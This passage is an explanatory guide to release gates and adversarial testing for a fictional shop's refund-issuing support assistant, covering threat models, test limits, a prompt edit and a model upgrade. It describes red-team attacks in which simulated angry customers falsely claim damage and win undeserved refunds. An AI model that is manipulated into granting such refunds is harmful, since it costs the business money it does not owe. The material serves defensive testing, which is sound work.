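Failure rates in the basic test ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral-Large-3. These rates include agents that resisted the attack but then failed to complete something the policy allowed. Adding fixed code checks on tool calls reduced the rates by only about 8 points on average, partly because such checks can miss violations evident only in the conversation. Ferndale's refund tool is much narrower than the 33 tools in that study, but a real shop should still expect to fail its first full test.

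Ferndale estimates that customers will make 300 attempts a month to get an undeserved refund, and that each success will cost it $25 on average. It is willing to lose $225 a month, which allows a success rate of 3%. The limit is therefore six successes in 400 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9% on the success rate. Seven would give 3.3%.

### The six gates

| Gate | Task | What Ferndale tests | Pass criterion | Time allowed | Owner | Record kept | Who may grant an exception, and its expiry |
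|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | PW.1.1, PW.2.1 | Threat model for each new tool, data source or permission | Every attacker goal has a control and a test | 2 hours | Assistant's lead developer | Threat model, objections and decisions | Head of engineering; day 8 of the cycle |
| Merge | PW.8.1, PW.8.2 | 60 stored conversations | No wrong recipient or leaked details; at most two other failures | 10 minutes | Developer making the change | Results and bundle version | Security engineer; day 8 |
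| Output validator | PW.5.1, PW.8.2 | 45 forged requests sent straight to the refund tool | All 45 get the expected response | 2 minutes at each merge | Payments developer | Requests and responses | Nobody |
| Release candidate | PO.4.1, PW.4.4, PW.8.2 | 1,000 attacks, 400 genuine requests, 400 policy questions | A separate limit for each group | One night and one day | Security engineer | Every run, settings, transcripts and decision | Finance director; 14 days. Nobody for wrong recipients or leaked details |
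| Staged release | PS.4.2 and PS.4.3 (draft 1.2), RV.2.2 | New bundle in 5% of conversations | No severe failure; at most 15 refunds in the first 100 conversations | 2 days | Release manager | Refund counts, complaints and rollbacks | Head of engineering, for urgent repairs; 24 hours |
| Log review | RV.1.1, PW.8.2 | 50 refunds and all disputed refusals each week | Every confirmed failure has a stored test before the next release | 2 hours a week | Support manager | Failure, cause and new test | Finance director; next release |

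The finance director grants exceptions for the release candidate because undeserved refunds come out of her budget and she is not responsible for the launch date. When an exception expires, the gate blocks the next release unless someone has fixed the fault or she has signed a new exception.

In the staged release, Ferndale would normally expect eight refunds in the first 100 conversations. If there are more than 15, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the release manager switches back to the old bundle and investigates. This would catch an assistant that gave refunds too freely to everyone, but probably not one that only a skilled liar could fool. Ferndale also has a switch that turns the assistant off and sends all conversations to staff. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means.

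The log review covers refunds the assistant wrongly refused as well as those it wrongly granted. If a customer proves that a refusal was wrong, that conversation also becomes a stored test. Otherwise the test suite would consist mostly of attacks, and each fix would probably lead the assistant to refuse more honest customers.

### A one-line edit to the prompt

The support manager adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions: "When a customer is upset, take their word for what happened." She has read dozens of complaints from people who received broken dishes and then had to argue about photographs. The edit is the only change to the assistant in this cycle.

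The short suite has one failure, which is within the limit of two, and the developer merges the edit. In the full test, 19 of 400 attempts to get an undeserved refund succeed, compared with four for the previous version and a limit of six. The success rate is now 4.75%, with an upper bound of 6.9%.

The security engineer finds that 17 of the 19 successes came from the 200 upset simulated customers. In a typical one, the customer wants to return a jug because of its colour, and the assistant tells her to send it back. She then says angrily that it is also cracked and uploads a photo of a closed box, and the assistant refunds her. The refund tool accepts the request because there is a photo and the price is below $40. All the stored attacks in the short suite were polite, so the new sentence had never applied to them. Tone also mattered for some models in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests,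 where commanding requests raised Mistral-Large-3's failure rate by 6.5 points.

The edit also does what the support manager wanted. The assistant handles 394 of 400 genuine requests correctly, up from 386. With 2,400 genuine requests a month, that would save staff about 48 conversations, worth $240 at $5 each. The extra undeserved refunds would cost

300 × (4.75% − 1%) × $25 = $281 a month

The support manager asks for an exception, arguing that $41 a month is a small price for treating upset customers better. But the calculation assumes that only half of dishonest customers will act upset. If word gets around that anger works, they could all do it, and 8.5% of attempts would succeed:

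300 × (8.5% − 1%) × $25 = $563 a month

The finance director refuses the exception. Ferndale uses the three decisions described in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026): promote a version, hold it or roll back. It holds this one. The website goes out on day 10 with the previous assistant, which needs no new test because customers already use the same bundle.

In the next cycle the support manager tries "When a customer is upset, apologise first and ask one question at a time." Five attacks succeed against this version and it handles 388 genuine requests correctly, so Ferndale releases it. The developers replace six of the polite attacks in the short suite with angry ones from the failed run. They keep the other 11 angry attacks out of the suite so they can use them to check later repairs.

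*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) reports similar problems with a system that sorts support tickets. In one example, an edit removed a policy reminder, and the rate of policy violations rose from zero to 12%. In another test, a revised prompt that included policy reminders made replies faster, but compliance on customer-support tickets fell from about 97% to 89%. Even well-intentioned edits therefore need testing. Maiorano blocks any version that violates policy, however well it scores overall.

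### A new model version from the provider

Four months later, the provider offers a new version of the model and announces that it will withdraw the old one in 60 days. Ferndale runs the full test on both versions with the same instructions.

| Result | Conversations | Limit | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on the wrong order or to the wrong account | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
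| Another customer's details disclosed | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undeserved refund for a "broken" item | 400 | At most 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Genuine request handled correctly | 400 | At least 380 | 388 | 396 |
| Returns policy stated wrongly | 400 | At most 6 | 4 | 13 |

The new version misstates the returns policy more than three times as often as the current one, and its 13 errors are well over the limit. It would still pass as an improvement on a single overall score, because it makes 18 mistakes in 1,800 conversations, compared with 21 for the current version. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression tests for language models, fails a version if its performance on any group of cases drops below the threshold.

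The difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally accurate, the new one would do this much worse about 2% of the time. The transcripts are stronger evidence that the new version is worse. In 11 of the 13 wrong answers, the new version summarised the policy in its own words and left out the rule that customers cannot return clearance items, whereas the current version usually quotes the policy.

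Maiorano found something similar when comparing models on finance questions. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 for keeping to its sources, while the older GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.78. He suspects the newer model scored lower because it paraphrased more and nobody had adapted the prompt to it.

Ferndale then estimates the monthly effect of switching:

- The drop in undeserved refunds from 1.25% to 0.25% saves 300 × 1% × $25 = $75.
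- Handling 99% of genuine requests correctly instead of 97% saves 2,400 × 2% × $5 = $240.
- Customers ask about returns 4,000 times a month, so an increase in wrong answers from 1% to 3.25% means 90 more. If a third of those customers send back a clearance item and Ferndale honours the mistake at $20 each, that costs $600.

Switching now would cost Ferndale a net $285 a month. Waiting one cycle for a repair means giving up about $160 in savings, and the old model will be available for another 60 days. Ferndale therefore holds back the new version. The decision would be harder if the current version leaked customers' addresses and the new one did not, because wrong answers about clearance items would then be the lesser problem.

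The developers change the assistant so that ordinary code inserts the exact policy text whenever a customer asks about returns. They then repeat the whole test. The new version gives two undeserved refunds, handles 395 requests correctly and misstates the policy once. It goes to 5% of conversations on day 10 and to everyone two days later.

Ferndale could wait only because the provider gave it enough notice. In the draft of SSDF 1.2, Booth and colleagues suggest keeping old versions of components until the move to new ones is complete, but a customer cannot keep a model that runs on someone else's servers. If the provider had given only a week's notice, the finance director could have granted a 14-day exception on condition that the assistant answered questions about returns with a link to the policy page.

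### A five-person team

A shop with five employees cannot spend a day reading transcripts every two weeks. It can avoid most of that work by not letting the assistant issue refunds. Instead, the assistant can prepare each request, and an employee can check the order and approve the refund. If the shop has 40 conversations a day, about three will involve a refund, which is few enough to check properly.

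The team could then drop the overnight test, the staged release and the weekly meeting about logs. It should keep:

- a one-page threat model, which someone other than its author reads
- the limits in the refund tool and their tests, since employees also make mistakes
- about 30 stored conversations, run before each release and whenever the model changes
- a log of the assistant's conversations and a way to switch it off.

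Someone other than the person who made the change should approve any exception, which should expire at the next release. In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues recommend documenting the parts of a model that secure development practices do not cover. For this team, that could be a short list of the tests it skipped, with reasons. Beginners can also use the public guides that Booth and colleagues list in the draft of SSDF 1.2, including Lipner's "SDL That Won't Break the Bank".

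If the team later wants the assistant to issue refunds by itself, the team will need to bring back the larger test. It could start with a daily cap of $50 and a test of 59 different attacks, all of which must fail. If they do, the team can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed no more than 5% of the time.

### A model producer

Ferndale's provider needs gates at stages that Ferndale never sees. The provider has to add the AI profile's tasks on training data, weights and monitoring (PW.3, PS.1.2, PS.1.3 and PO.5.3). If the model may have dangerous abilities, the provider also needs capability thresholds, with gates before training, internal use and release.

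The model's producer has other duties because many companies receive the same model. Booth and colleagues recommend supplying digital signatures or hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) so that customers can check that nobody has altered the model they downloaded. They also recommend tracking which models the producer trained on sensitive data, such as health records, and considering whether to restrict those models to people already allowed to see the data.

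The provider cannot know about Ferndale's clearance items, but it can test each new version on a wide range of customer-service tasks and publish the results for each kind of task. If the provider had warned in its release notes that the new version paraphrases source documents more often, Ferndale could have prepared the repair before running its first test. The provider also decides how long an old version stays available, which limits how long customers can delay upgrading or still roll back.
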